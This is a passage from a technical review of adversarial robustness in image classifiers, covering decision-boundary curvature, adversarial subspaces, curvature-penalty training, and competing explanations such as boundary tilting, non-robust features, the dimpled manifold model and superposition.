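Adversarial training also changes how perturbations for different images and norms relate to one another. In *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021) attacked two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets. One network was trained with natural training and the other with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, using ℓ∞ perturbations.

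For each network, they computed the singular vectors of the ℓ2 perturbations across the dataset, then measured how much of the ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations lay along each vector. In the naturally trained network, the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations were spread over almost all of the roughly 3,000 directions. In the adversarially trained network, all three kinds were concentrated in the first 250 directions. Beyond the first 250, the average squared component was less than 10% of its maximum.

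This is a count of directions shared across the dataset, not of adversarial directions around one image. A single image could have 50 or more adversarial directions within a shared set of 250, so the result is compatible with what Paiton and colleagues found. The participation ratio that Salvatore and colleagues estimated for class regions in the most robust networks also happens to be about 250, but it measures the spread of images, not of perturbations. The count depends on the 10% cut-off, and a taller peak in the first few directions would lower the count even if the rest of the curve stayed the same.

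Patil and colleagues attribute the alignment to a flatter boundary, reasoning that the three attacks find different parts of a curved boundary but move in the same direction towards a flat one. This can't be the full explanation, because the best perturbation depends on the norm even when the boundary is perfectly flat. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations are usually fairly well aligned, but the ℓ1 perturbation changes so few pixel values that it can be nearly orthogonal to both. For all three to share 250 directions, the gradients probably also had to become more similar across images. This would fit the frequency results, in which the boundary receded most in fine detail, leaving broader patterns as the easier way to attack.

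Attacks under the three norms may point in similar directions, but this alignment does not protect a network against all of them unless the decision boundary is also far enough away for each attack's budget. Networks trained with four methods that use only ℓ∞ perturbations were about 15% to 20% accurate when the attacker could choose the most effective of the three norms. Patil and colleagues added noise to the input during training, with more noise in the pixel values that ℓ2 attacks changed most, and this raised accuracy by 14 to 20 percentage points.

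### More distance than robustness requires

Moving a boundary away from one class is useful only up to a point, because it moves the boundary towards the class on the other side. If a network keeps its boundary far from pictures of cats, it may classify some unusual pictures of dogs as cats.

In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that adversarial training causes an unwarranted increase in the distance to the decision boundary along certain adversarial directions. They argue that this contributes to the loss of clean accuracy. They added mislabelled examples to the training data to limit how far the boundary can recede, and accuracy improved notably without any loss of robustness. Because reducing the excess distance restored some of the accuracy, this is stronger evidence for their argument than a correlation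 between distance and accuracy would be.

*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* reports that the excess grows with the training budget. It is worst for images that start close to the boundary. Their perturbed versions can land well inside another class's region, among unmodified images of that class, and training then has to give different labels to neighbouring points. The paper proposes pushing the boundary out more gently, so that it keeps more of the shape it has in a naturally trained network.

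The ResNet-50 in the study by Paiton and colleagues may have some of this excess. Its training required a distance of 0.5, but the median distance was about 0.84 along the first direction and 1.5 along the tenth, and its clean accuracy was 4.4 percentage points lower than the naturally trained network's. These figures aren't enough to establish an excess, because distances vary between images and the median must exceed 0.5 for most images to be safe at 0.5. Identifying an excess would require knowing where each boundary should be, which depends on when a person would say the ship had become a car.

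## Curvature of the boundary before and after adversarial training

The distances that Paiton and colleagues measured imply that the boundary bends around many images, both before and after adversarial training. But they give only a rough idea of how sharply it bends, or in how many directions. Two-dimensional slices don't show this reliably either. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out in their review that the boundary ranges from strongly curved to almost flat in different slices through the same image. Comparing networks requires a number for the curvature at each point of the boundary.

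### Principal curvatures

F(x) is the score of one chosen wrong class minus the score of the correct class. F is negative where the correct class scores higher, positive where the wrong class does, and zero on the boundary between them. At a boundary point, the gradient ∇F is perpendicular to the boundary and points into the wrong class. The directions orthogonal to the gradient make up the tangent space, which is flat and touches the boundary at that point. For CIFAR-10, the tangent space has 3,071 dimensions.

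Curvature measures how quickly the boundary departs from the sheet. A short step along the sheet leaves F unchanged to a first approximation, so any change comes from the second derivatives of F, which the Hessian matrix H collects. For a tangent direction v of length 1, the curvature is

κ(v) = vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖

where vᵀHv is the second derivative of F along v. After a step of length t, the boundary has bent about ½κt² away from the sheet. With F defined this way, a positive curvature means that it has bent towards the image's side. If the image is inside a sphere, the sphere's surface has positive curvature, and if the image is outside, the curvature is negative. (Papers that subtract the two scores in the opposite order need an extra minus sign.)

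The first principal direction is the tangent direction with the largest curvature. Each later one has the largest curvature among the tangent directions orthogonal to the earlier ones. Their curvatures are the principal curvatures, and the average of all of them is the mean curvature. They are also the eigenvalues, on the tangent space, of

PHP / ‖∇F‖, with P = I − nnᵀ

where n is the gradient scaled to length 1. Multiplying a vector by P removes its component along n. Doubling every score in the network doubles both H and ∇F, so the curvatures depend only on the boundary itself.

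The principal curvatures within a k-dimensional subspace of the tangent space are the eigenvalues of the k × k matrix with entries uᵢᵀHuⱼ/‖∇F‖, where u₁, …, u_k are an orthonormal basis for the subspace. They lie between the smallest and largest principal curvatures of the whole boundary at that point. These curvatures depend heavily on the subspace. If 50 of the boundary's 3,071 principal curvatures are 1 and the rest are 0, the curvature along a random tangent direction averages 50/3,071, or about 0.016, while every direction in the span of the 50 corresponding principal directions has a curvature of 1.

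### Checking the formulas on a sphere

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier papers used incorrect curvature formulas, with errors of several orders of magnitude in some cases. They test formulas on a sphere of radius r, whose principal curvatures are all 1/r. The definition above gives this value. If F(x) = ‖x‖² − r², the gradient is 2x, which has length 2r on the sphere, and H is twice the identity matrix, so the curvature along any tangent direction is 2/(2r) = 1/r.

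One of the formulas they reject, from a 2016 paper by Poole and colleagues, is the same expression PHP/‖∇F‖. In D dimensions this matrix has D eigenvalues, but the sphere has only D − 1 principal curvatures. The extra eigenvalue belongs to the direction n and is zero because P removes that direction.

Paiton and colleagues compared all D eigenvalues with 1/r and averaged the errors. A single extra zero eigenvalue produces an average error of 1/(Dr), which matches the errors they report: in two dimensions, 5 for a radius of 0.1 and 0.5 for a radius of 1, and in ten dimensions, 0.01 for a radius of 10. The other D − 1 eigenvalues must therefore be right, and dropping the zero corrects the formula. Fawzi and colleagues had already defined the principal curvatures as the nonzero eigenvalues.

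Paiton and colleagues instead propose a formula that treats the boundary as a graph, with one coordinate as a height above the others. If the height axis points along the gradient, their formula reduces to the tangent part of H/‖∇F‖, so the two methods agree. Their printed expression for the graph's second derivatives contains an error, since swapping two coordinates changes its value when it shouldn't. Testing the expression on a sphere wouldn't expose the error, because the terms involved are zero there. The error also has no effect if the height axis follows the gradient.

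Their criticism of a second formula, which appears in Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, is partly right. The formula uses P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ without scaling the gradient to length 1. On the sphere, this still gives the correct tangent curvatures, but the extra eigenvalue becomes (1 − 4r²)²/r. For a radius of 10, it is nearly 16,000, while the true curvatures are 0.1. On less symmetrical surfaces, the mistake can also distort the other eigenvalues.

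Paiton and colleagues report larger errors for this formula than the printed version produces, by a factor of up to nearly 200 in ten dimensions, so their code may have tested something slightly different. The missing scaling may also be only a misprint. Fawzi and colleagues print the same P but describe it as the projection onto the tangent space, which is correct only when the gradient has length 1. So the sphere test is not a reason to discard the earlier curvature measurements.

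### Curvature that many images share

Curvature can explain why a single perturbation fools a network on many images. Suppose an image is at distance r from the boundary, and along some tangent direction v the boundary bends around the image at least as tightly as a circle of radius R. By Pythagoras's theorem, an image that moves along v crosses the boundary within a distance of

√(2Rr − r²)

Even a slight bend in the boundary changes the distance to it substantially. With r = 1 and R = 50, the distance is about 10, whereas a typical random line in the CIFAR-10 input space would reach a flat boundary at about 55.

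If the boundary bends this way along the same direction v for many images, one perturbation along v can fool the network on all of them. The reverse perturbation works too, because the circle curves around the image on both sides, whereas only one of the two perturbations would cross a flat boundary.

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* turns this argument into a theorem. It assumes an m-dimensional subspace in which the boundary has a curvature of at least κ along most directions, for almost every image. Taking the distance to the boundary as 1, a universal perturbation then exists with a length of order

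1/√κ + 1/(κ√m)

The second term allows for a perturbation that happens to point away from an image's nearest boundary. It shrinks as m grows, because a random vector in a large subspace is nearly orthogonal to any given direction. (The paper prints one inequality in the theorem's assumption the wrong way round, but the proof uses the right one.)

The paper tests the idea on LeNet, a small convolutional network, with CIFAR-10. It averages the projected Hessians at the nearest boundary points of 100 training images and takes the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The boundary near images not used in this calculation was also positively curved, on average, within the span of the first few eigenvectors. Random vectors from this span fooled the network on nearly 85% of validation images, although they were a fifth as long as the random noise required to fool it on most images.

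The usual algorithm for universal perturbations had a similar success rate but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the span of the shortest paths to the boundary did worse, though they would be enough if only flat boundaries mattered. The curved subspaces of two different network designs also partly overlapped, which would help explain why universal perturbations transfer between networks.

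Jetley and colleagues confirmed the predicted symmetry. Moving images either way along a class's most positively curved direction pushed more and more of them into that class, while moving them along its most negatively curved direction pushed images out of it.

However, positively and negatively curved directions were about equally useful for classification, and the common directions of DeepFool perturbations, which come from gradients alone, worked in much the same way. Strong curvature may therefore mark the directions to which the network is most sensitive, without being a separate cause of the vulnerability. The experiment in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* did not vary curvature and sensitivity separately, so it does not fully support the paper's claim that curvature is "the governing factor".

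### Both signs at every boundary point

Paiton and colleagues found both positive and negative principal curvatures at every boundary point they examined. In naturally trained networks, the mean curvature near test images tended to be negative, so on average the boundary bent away from the image.

Fawzi and colleagues found the same bias in two CIFAR-10 networks in 2017 and used it to detect adversarial examples. An image just across the boundary is on the other side of the same bend, so the sign of the curvature reverses. The mean curvature was negative for 97% and 94% of original images in the two networks, and positive for 96% and 93% of images that a small perturbation had pushed across the boundary. (Their table labels the signs the opposite way from their text.) This fits the evidence from He and colleagues that barely misclassified images lie at the tips of narrow regions.

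The detector also worked on ImageNet, where its accuracy was above 95% for GoogLeNet. When it flagged an image, the class with the most positive curvature was usually the original one, and choosing that class recovered the correct label for 74% to 92% of perturbed images, depending on the network. The detector became less accurate when Fawzi and colleagues made the perturbations two and five times longer, because it depends on the image being very close to the boundary.

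The argument about universal perturbations can hold even when the mean curvature is negative, because the mean covers thousands of directions and the argument needs positive curvature in only a small subspace. Fawzi and colleagues found that the directions in which the boundary curves strongly are partly the same for different images. Projecting a typical adversarial perturbation onto the span of 200 shared directions kept about 60% of its length, compared with 25% for a random vector and 10% for the difference between two images.

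It is harder to reconcile the negative mean with the many nearby boundary points in orthogonal directions. Those points imply that the boundary bends towards the image, yet in naturally trained networks the mean curvature also tended to be negative within the adversarial subspaces. There are several possible reasons:

- Principal curvatures describe the boundary in a tiny neighbourhood of one point, while the orthogonal directions reach it at widely separated points.
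- The calculation handles one wrong class at a time. Where the boundaries with two wrong classes meet, they can form a corner that wraps around the image even if each of them bends away from it.
- At the nearest boundary point, positive curvature can't exceed 1/r, because a tighter bend would bring the boundary closer than its nearest point. Negative curvature has no such limit, which could pull the mean down.

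### A flatter boundary, but also a more distant one

Paiton and colleagues took 50 test images and measured curvature at boundary points along ten adversarial directions from each. They trained networks with a smooth activation function because a ReLU network consists of flat pieces whose second derivatives are zero. The change of activation function barely affected accuracy.

Adversarial training brought the principal curvatures closer to zero. The change was larger in adversarial subspaces than in random ones, as expected if a small number of directions account for most of the curvature. Training also flattened the boundary between pairs of test images, but less than it flattened the boundary near each image. A smaller test on the WideResNet, with ten images and eight directions per image, gave similar results. After adversarial training, the MNIST network had more curvature left in its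 adversarial subspaces than the CIFAR-10 network did.

Part of this flattening follows from the greater distance to the boundary, since magnifying an image's surroundings eight times would by itself cut every curvature to an eighth. Multiplying each curvature by the distance to the boundary removes this effect and would show whether the boundary has also changed shape. Paiton and colleagues plot their curvatures without this adjustment.

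Their distances allow a rough estimate of the curvature. For the naturally trained ResNet-50, the median distances along the first and tenth directions were about 0.11 and 0.17, which fit a circle of radius 0.19 around the image. After adversarial training, they were about 0.84 and 1.5, which fit a radius of 1.8. The radius grew ninefold, but only from 1.7 to 2.1 times the shortest distance. By this estimate, most of the flattening comes from the change in scale. The estimate ignores differences between classes and treats the boundary as a single circle, so it can't replace a direct measurement.

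In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) studied the curvature of the loss instead of the boundary. They took a naturally trained ResNet-18 and trained it for 20 more epochs on DeepFool examples from CIFAR-10. In slices through test images, the boundary became flatter and farther from the images.

They then estimated the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian at 100 test images by comparing the gradient at each image with the gradient a short distance away. This measures curvature over a small neighbourhood and avoids relying on ReLU's second derivatives, which are zero. The largest eigenvalues fell sharply after the extra training.

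The effect also appears in attack results. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the original network was 38.0% accurate against a single gradient step and 0.2% accurate against 20 steps. After the extra training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. When the loss is almost linear, a single step works nearly as well as many because recomputing the gradient gains the attacker little.

### Why a curved loss brings the boundary closer

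Loss curvature affects distance through a simple calculation. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the answer, g the gradient of the loss at the image, and ν the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, which is assumed to be positive. If the loss is quadratic near the image, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that the shortest successful perturbation has a length of at least

(‖g‖/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

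When c and ‖g‖ are both 1, the bound approaches 1 as ν approaches zero. It falls to 1/2 at ν = 4 and 1/3 at ν = 12. The loss starts with the same slope in each case but steepens faster when the curvature is higher, so a shorter perturbation is enough.

The bound is exact if the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. The average cosine between these two directions was 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

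This calculation also resolves an apparent conflict with the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. With no curvature, the distance is c/‖g‖, which is still short if the gradient is large, so a linear classifier can be very easy to fool even though its boundary is perfectly flat. Reducing curvature therefore helps only if the gradient doesn't grow enough to offset this.

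### Training with a curvature penalty

If lower curvature causes robustness, it should be possible to make a network robust by reducing its curvature directly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this with a method called CURE, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on unmodified images:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

Here ℓ is the loss, z is the sign vector of its gradient, scaled to length 1, and h is the step size. The penalty is zero if the gradient stays the same along the step, however steep the loss is. They chose this direction because the loss tends to curve strongly along it, so they did not need to penalise all 3,072 directions separately. They trained with the penalty for 20 epochs, starting from naturally trained networks.

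The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured by a 20-step attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Network and measure | Natural training | Curvature penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean accuracy | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

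With the penalty, the two networks reached 83% and 90% of the robust accuracy they reached with adversarial training. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the penalty raised robust accuracy from 0.9% to 28.4%, compared with 33% for adversarial training. During training with the penalty, curvature fell and robust accuracy rose, and the final curvature profile closely resembled that of an adversarially trained network.

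Gradient masking could have produced the same figures, since the penalty acts directly on gradients. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore tried attacks with up to 100 steps, which lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only to 41.1%. An attack that doesn't use gradients was weaker and left it at 44.5%.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a stricter test. Under AutoAttack, the robust accuracy of the networks trained with the curvature penalty fell to 38.50% for the WideResNet and 33.70% for the ResNet-18. The standard adversarially trained network fell by a similar amount, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. In the same evaluation, five defences with reported accuracies between 57% and 69% lost 23 to 40 percentage points. The curvature penalty therefore does provide real robustness, though the larger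 network trained with it is still 5.5 points below the adversarially trained one.

Qin and colleagues (2019) proposed a related defence that trains the network to keep its loss close to linear throughout the perturbation budget. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.84%, slightly above the figure originally reported. This was higher than the accuracy of the standard adversarially trained network, but the two networks differed in more than the linearity penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of linearity.

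### How far the penalty supports a causal link

The experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the training objective to reduce curvature, and the networks became more robust. They conclude that the fall in curvature causes the robustness of adversarially trained networks.

The penalty may also have reduced the slope of the loss. When a network assigns the correct class a probability near 1, the loss and its gradient at the image are close to zero. The penalty is then roughly the squared length of the gradient at the shifted point, so lowering the penalty makes the loss less steep near the image as well as less curved. Both changes increase the distance to the boundary in the quadratic model. Separating their effects would require comparing networks with the same slope but different curvature.

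The penalty also acts on the loss around the image, which is not the same as the curvature of the boundary. Rescaling all the scores, for example, changes the loss's Hessian but doesn't move the boundary. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a slowly and evenly rising loss makes a network robust than that the shape of the boundary does.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count two gradient computations for their curvature penalty, compared with about ten for a strong attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) reports that explicit curvature penalties made training about four times slower than usual in its experiments, because they generally need second derivatives. The paper studies the stability of attributions, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to an answer, and treats adversarial training as one way to limit curvature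 in input space.

Other recent papers report links between robustness and curvature, but they measure different things. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) studies how sharply the path of a network's internal activations turns as the input image changes. In a ResNet-50, adversarial training made this path straighter than the path of the input pixels, while a design that makes the network less sensitive to small image shifts had only a slight effect.

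*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measures how the loss curves as the weights change, with the images held fixed. Flatness in this sense does not guarantee a flat decision boundary. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) points out that one such measure, which has been used as a certificate of robustness, can change when a network's weights are rewritten in a way that leaves every prediction and decision boundary the same.

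## Whether adversarial subspaces explain adversarial examples

The case for treating adversarial subspaces as an explanation of adversarial examples, not just a measurement, rests on three claims. First, the decision boundary is close to almost every test input in many directions. Second, this closeness comes from how the trained network behaves across input space, not from the attack used to find it. Third, changing the geometry changes how vulnerable the network is.

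### Near in many directions

The best evidence for the first claim is that Paiton and colleagues found 50 nearby boundary points in orthogonal directions around every CIFAR-10 image they tested. A single flat boundary is unlikely to produce 50 nearest-boundary directions, although it can produce a high count with the gradient-aligned method. Errors in the search can only overstate the distances, so they can't make the boundary seem closer than it is.

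The claim is weaker for handwritten digits. Johnson and Rim ran AutoAttack, one of the strongest standard attacks, on a naturally trained MNIST network with a budget of 10% of each image's norm, an ℓ2 length of about 0.9. The attack succeeded on 28.01% of the digits, so for most digits it found no boundary within that distance in any direction.

### A property of the network or of the attack

Researchers find most adversarial directions by following the gradient of the loss, so the resulting subspace could reflect the search more than the network. Different searches have also found very different numbers of adversarial directions in the same network. The usual reply is that attacks without gradients also succeed, and that perturbations made for one network often fool another. Johnson and Rim test this more directly by computing a subspace from a network's weights and activations, without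 running any attack.

Let v be the vector of the negative entries in a ReLU layer's input z, scaled to length 1. Removing the component of z along v gives the same result as the ReLU:

ReLU(z) = (I − vvᵀ)z

Making this substitution at every layer turns the network, for that one image, into a product of matrices (with some added constants). Multiplying out the product gives a fixed part, which is the network with its ReLUs deleted, and a correction that depends on the image. The correction responds to the input only along the directions

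W₁ᵀW₂ᵀ … W_ℓᵀv_ℓ, one for each ReLU layer ℓ

where W₁, …, W_ℓ are the weight matrices up to that layer. In other words, Johnson and Rim take the values that each ReLU removed and carry them back to the pixels through the earlier weights. The substitution is exact at the image itself but only approximate around it, because a real ReLU layer switches each negative entry off separately.

Their convolutional network has three ReLU layers and two max-pooling steps, each of which keeps the largest of four neighbouring values. The two steps can be rewritten as four more ReLU layers, because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). The subspace therefore has seven dimensions out of 784.

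Removing this subspace from AutoAttack's perturbations cut their success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension cut it only to 25.42%. The seven directions were calculated without any information from the attack, so the overlap is good evidence that the attack exploits a weakness already present in the network.

It is weaker evidence that the perturbations lie inside the subspace. Seven random dimensions contain on average less than 1% of a perturbation's squared length, yet removing them undid about one attack in eleven. Many of the perturbations must barely cross the boundary, so removing even a modest component can undo them. A useful control would be to remove only the loss gradient, a single direction that might have as large an effect.

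These seven directions are also not adversarial in the sense used for the counts. When Johnson and Rim moved digits both ways along each one, by up to three times AutoAttack's budget, they fooled the network on only 7.79% of digits, compared with 1.88% for random directions. The subspace also depends on how the network is written. Using a more compact ReLU expression for max-pooling gives different directions but leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

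### Changing the geometry

The third claim is nearly true by definition. Robust accuracy is the share of images that are correctly classified and whose boundary lies beyond the budget, so moving the boundary outwards raises it automatically. Adversarial training can't test the claim well, because it directly targets errors within the budget. A better test is to change some other property of the network and check whether robustness improves. The curvature penalty did this with some success, and Johnson and Rim's training method is another attempt.

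For each ReLU layer, they pass the removed values through the later layers to the class scores, again without the ReLUs. They add a random multiple of the resulting vector to the network's scores and penalise the network if this shifts its answer. The penalty therefore acts on the output vectors that correspond to the seven input directions, without ever moving the image along those directions. Training needs no input gradients, and an epoch takes about as long as one of adversarial training with 2.8 attack steps.

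The table gives accuracy on MNIST under AutoAttack. The two defended networks trained with a budget of 0.075.

| ℓ2 budget as a share of the image's norm | Natural training | Johnson and Rim's penalty | 40-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 99.10% | 99.20% | 99.16% |
| 0.05 | 95.47% | 97.50% | 98.10% |
| 0.10 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 93.69% |
| 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 76.03% |

Matching 40-step training at budgets up to 0.012 is easy, since the naturally trained network is also 99.10% accurate at that limit and all three networks are within ten test images of one another. The larger budgets are more informative, though the penalty does worse than adversarial training there. At 0.10, the penalty provides about three quarters of the improvement that adversarial training does. Gradient masking probably does not explain this improvement, because perturbations made for other networks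 were less effective against the penalised network than perturbations made for it.

The experiment covers one small network on MNIST, which Johnson and Rim chose from 25 training runs by validation accuracy. The penalised output vectors also became about a hundred times shorter, so the network may simply have become less sensitive overall. Showing that these particular directions matter would require penalising the network's response along seven other directions and finding a smaller benefit.

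The evidence for the third claim has a larger gap. These interventions changed the distance to the boundary, the slope of the loss or its curvature, but none changed the number of adversarial directions while keeping the nearest boundary at the same distance. Salvatore and colleagues found that networks with lower-dimensional class regions were more robust, but that is a correlation across 18 existing networks. The dimension of an adversarial subspace might therefore have no effect of its own.

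### What the geometry leaves unexplained

Even if all three claims hold, saying that the boundary is close in many directions may only restate that the network is vulnerable, because an image has an adversarial example within ε exactly when the network's answer changes within ε.

The geometry does add something to that, because vulnerability alone doesn't imply any particular number of adversarial directions or amount of curvature. These quantities help predict how well an attack will work when it is restricted to a random subspace or uses the same perturbation on every image. But they don't explain why training on ordinary images produces such a boundary. Several accounts try to explain this.

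### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin start from the fact that images vary a lot in some directions of input space and very little in others. Tilting a flat boundary along a low-variance direction brings it much closer to the images but leaves nearly all of them on the same side. In one of their examples, the variance along the tilting direction is a millionth of the variance along the direction that separates the classes. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the classification of only 0.2% of inputs, but shrinks the typical distance to the boundary by a factor of about six.

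They measure tilt relative to the boundary that perpendicularly bisects the line between the average images of two classes. If another boundary passes through the same midpoint at an angle δ to this one, its distance from each average image is the original distance multiplied by cos δ.

Their clearest experiment uses two artificial classes of images. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates the classes by the widest margin, and it learned to use only the right half. Pushing an image to the classifier's boundary turns its right half grey, which a person would find ambiguous too, so the classifier has no adversarial examples in any useful sense.

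Tanay and Griffin then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no rule can classify reliably. A classifier allowed to misclassify some training images tilted by only about 3°. One that had to fit every training image tilted by about 87°, and barely visible, noise-like changes could fool it. They found the same pattern with handwritten 3s and 7s when they relaxed the regularisation, which limits how closely a classifier fits its training data. The tilt rose from about 4° to 83°, and test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation.

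They propose better regularisation, and for a linear classifier adversarial training does much the same. An attack of length ε lowers the correct class's score by ε times the length of the weight vector, so training against the attack penalises large weights. On this account, adversarial training should turn the boundary away from directions in which images vary little. This fits Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' finding that the boundary moved farthest in high frequencies, where natural images have little variance.

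The account fits deep networks less well. Tanay and Griffin suggest that adversarial examples for these networks also come from overfitting, but networks that do very well on new images are still easy to fool, and ordinary penalties on the weights have not fixed this. Even in the linear case, regularisation worked only when the classifier used the original pixel values. After standard preprocessing that gives the data equal variance in every direction, a regularised classifier had a test error of only 1.5%, yet changes of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it.

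### Predictive but non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues argued that the vulnerability comes from patterns that help to predict an image's class. These patterns work on new images as well as on the training set, but a small change to the image can reverse them. Training rewards accuracy, so the network uses them whether or not people can see them.

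*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* describes their best-known experiment in a simplified form with two classes, cats and guacamole:

1. Train a network to tell cats from guacamole.
2. Use it to turn every training image into an adversarial example of the other class.
3. Give each altered image the wrong label, so that the slightly altered cats count as guacamole and the reverse.
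4. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on ordinary photographs.

Every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person, yet the new network correctly classified a large share of the ordinary test images. The perturbations must therefore contain information about the classes that also applies to ordinary images. That would be surprising if they worked only because of accidents in one network's training.

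On this account, adversarial training should make a network rely on different patterns. The attack keeps reversing the fragile patterns, so they stop predicting the label and the network should rely on them less. Because those patterns were useful, accuracy on unmodified images should fall. Experiments by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues support part of this prediction: removing high frequencies from the training images was enough to move the decision boundary farther from the images in those frequencies.

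*The Dimpled Manifold Model* criticizes the account for not making clear what makes some features more robust than others. Salvatore and colleagues object that reliance on particular features would not explain why a robust network's entire class regions have a lower dimension. Their objection depends on the accuracy of their dimension estimates, which partly reflect the noise images from which the search began.

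### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, who proposed the dimpled manifold model, attribute adversarial examples to the order in which training shapes the decision boundary. Natural images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than input space. In their model, training first pulls the boundary close to this surface, whatever the labels are. It then bends the boundary into shallow dimples, so that the boundary passes just below the examples of one class and just above those of the other. A steep gradient perpendicular to the surface lets shallow dimples separate the classes, but it also means that a small step off the surface reaches the wrong class.

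The model can also explain the experiment with wrong labels differently. Suppose the cats lie slightly above the first network's boundary and the guacamole slightly below it. The attack moves the cats down across the boundary and the guacamole up. A second network that learns the wrong labels has to place its boundary just above the lowered cats and just below the raised guacamole, almost where the first boundary was. Ordinary cats and guacamole are therefore on their correct sides. Both accounts predict this result, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

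To test whether the boundary follows the image surface, Shamir and colleagues approximated the surface with autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. On CIFAR-10, the average distance to an adversarial example was 0.3 for an unrestricted attack, 1.87 for an attack confined to directions along the surface, and 0.305 for one confined to directions off the surface.

The square-root law predicts a large increase even in a random subspace of the same dimension, so a sixfold increase is weaker evidence than it may seem. The paper doesn't compare its distances with this prediction, but readers can do so from its figures.

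| Dataset | Dimensions along the surface | Measured increase in distance | Expected in a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.6 times | 7.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 6.2 times | 4.9 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.7 times | 6.5 times |

If the boundary ran nearly parallel to the image surface, attacks along the surface should do much worse than attacks in a random subspace. They did somewhat worse on CIFAR-10, slightly better on ImageNet and much better on MNIST. The surface is also a rough approximation, since the average CIFAR-10 image was 7.88 away from its reconstruction, about 26 times its distance from the nearest adversarial example. These measurements give the model little support, though a more accurate surface might produce a different result.

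The paper also reports that the distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs and then levelled off. This is consistent with an early phase in which the boundary approaches the images, but the distance was already small before training began.

According to this model, adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples. The boundary moves farther from the images in directions off the surface but stays about as far away along the surface. Attacks on the trained network should then follow the surface more, which would explain why the perturbations start to resemble the target class. Shamir and colleagues leave open why perturbations transfer between networks.

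### Features in superposition

A more recent account concerns how networks store what they learn. It treats each feature that a network represents, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 orthogonal directions. A network can store more features than that by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. If feature i has direction v_i and strength a_i, the value that the network reads for feature j is

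a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i), summed over all other features i

The sum is interference from the other features. It usually stays small because few features are active in a normal image. An attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing the signs so that the interference adds up.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that a small artificial network became more vulnerable as it stored more features per dimension, but did not firmly conclude that this explains adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment with networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When they made each feature active less often, the networks stored more features and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension and, in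 the networks they compared in detail, cut the overlap between features by about half.

Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a real image network, so they tested only whether adversarial training reduces it. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, on several versions of an ImageNet network. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust versions. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other likely cause. But a robust network's activations might vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap.

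*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) used an artificial task in which a network must pick the class with the most evidence. When the network's middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Attacks succeeded when the layer was narrower, which made the classes overlap. The overlap also affected how often perturbations transferred between networks, which was 5% of the time when the input features were independent and 98% when strong correlations in the data forced every network into nearly the same arrangement.

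Stevinson and colleagues also show that attacks closely match the direction their theory predicts, with cosines of 0.92 or more. This match is unsurprising because their network is linear and the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, which any gradient attack would follow.

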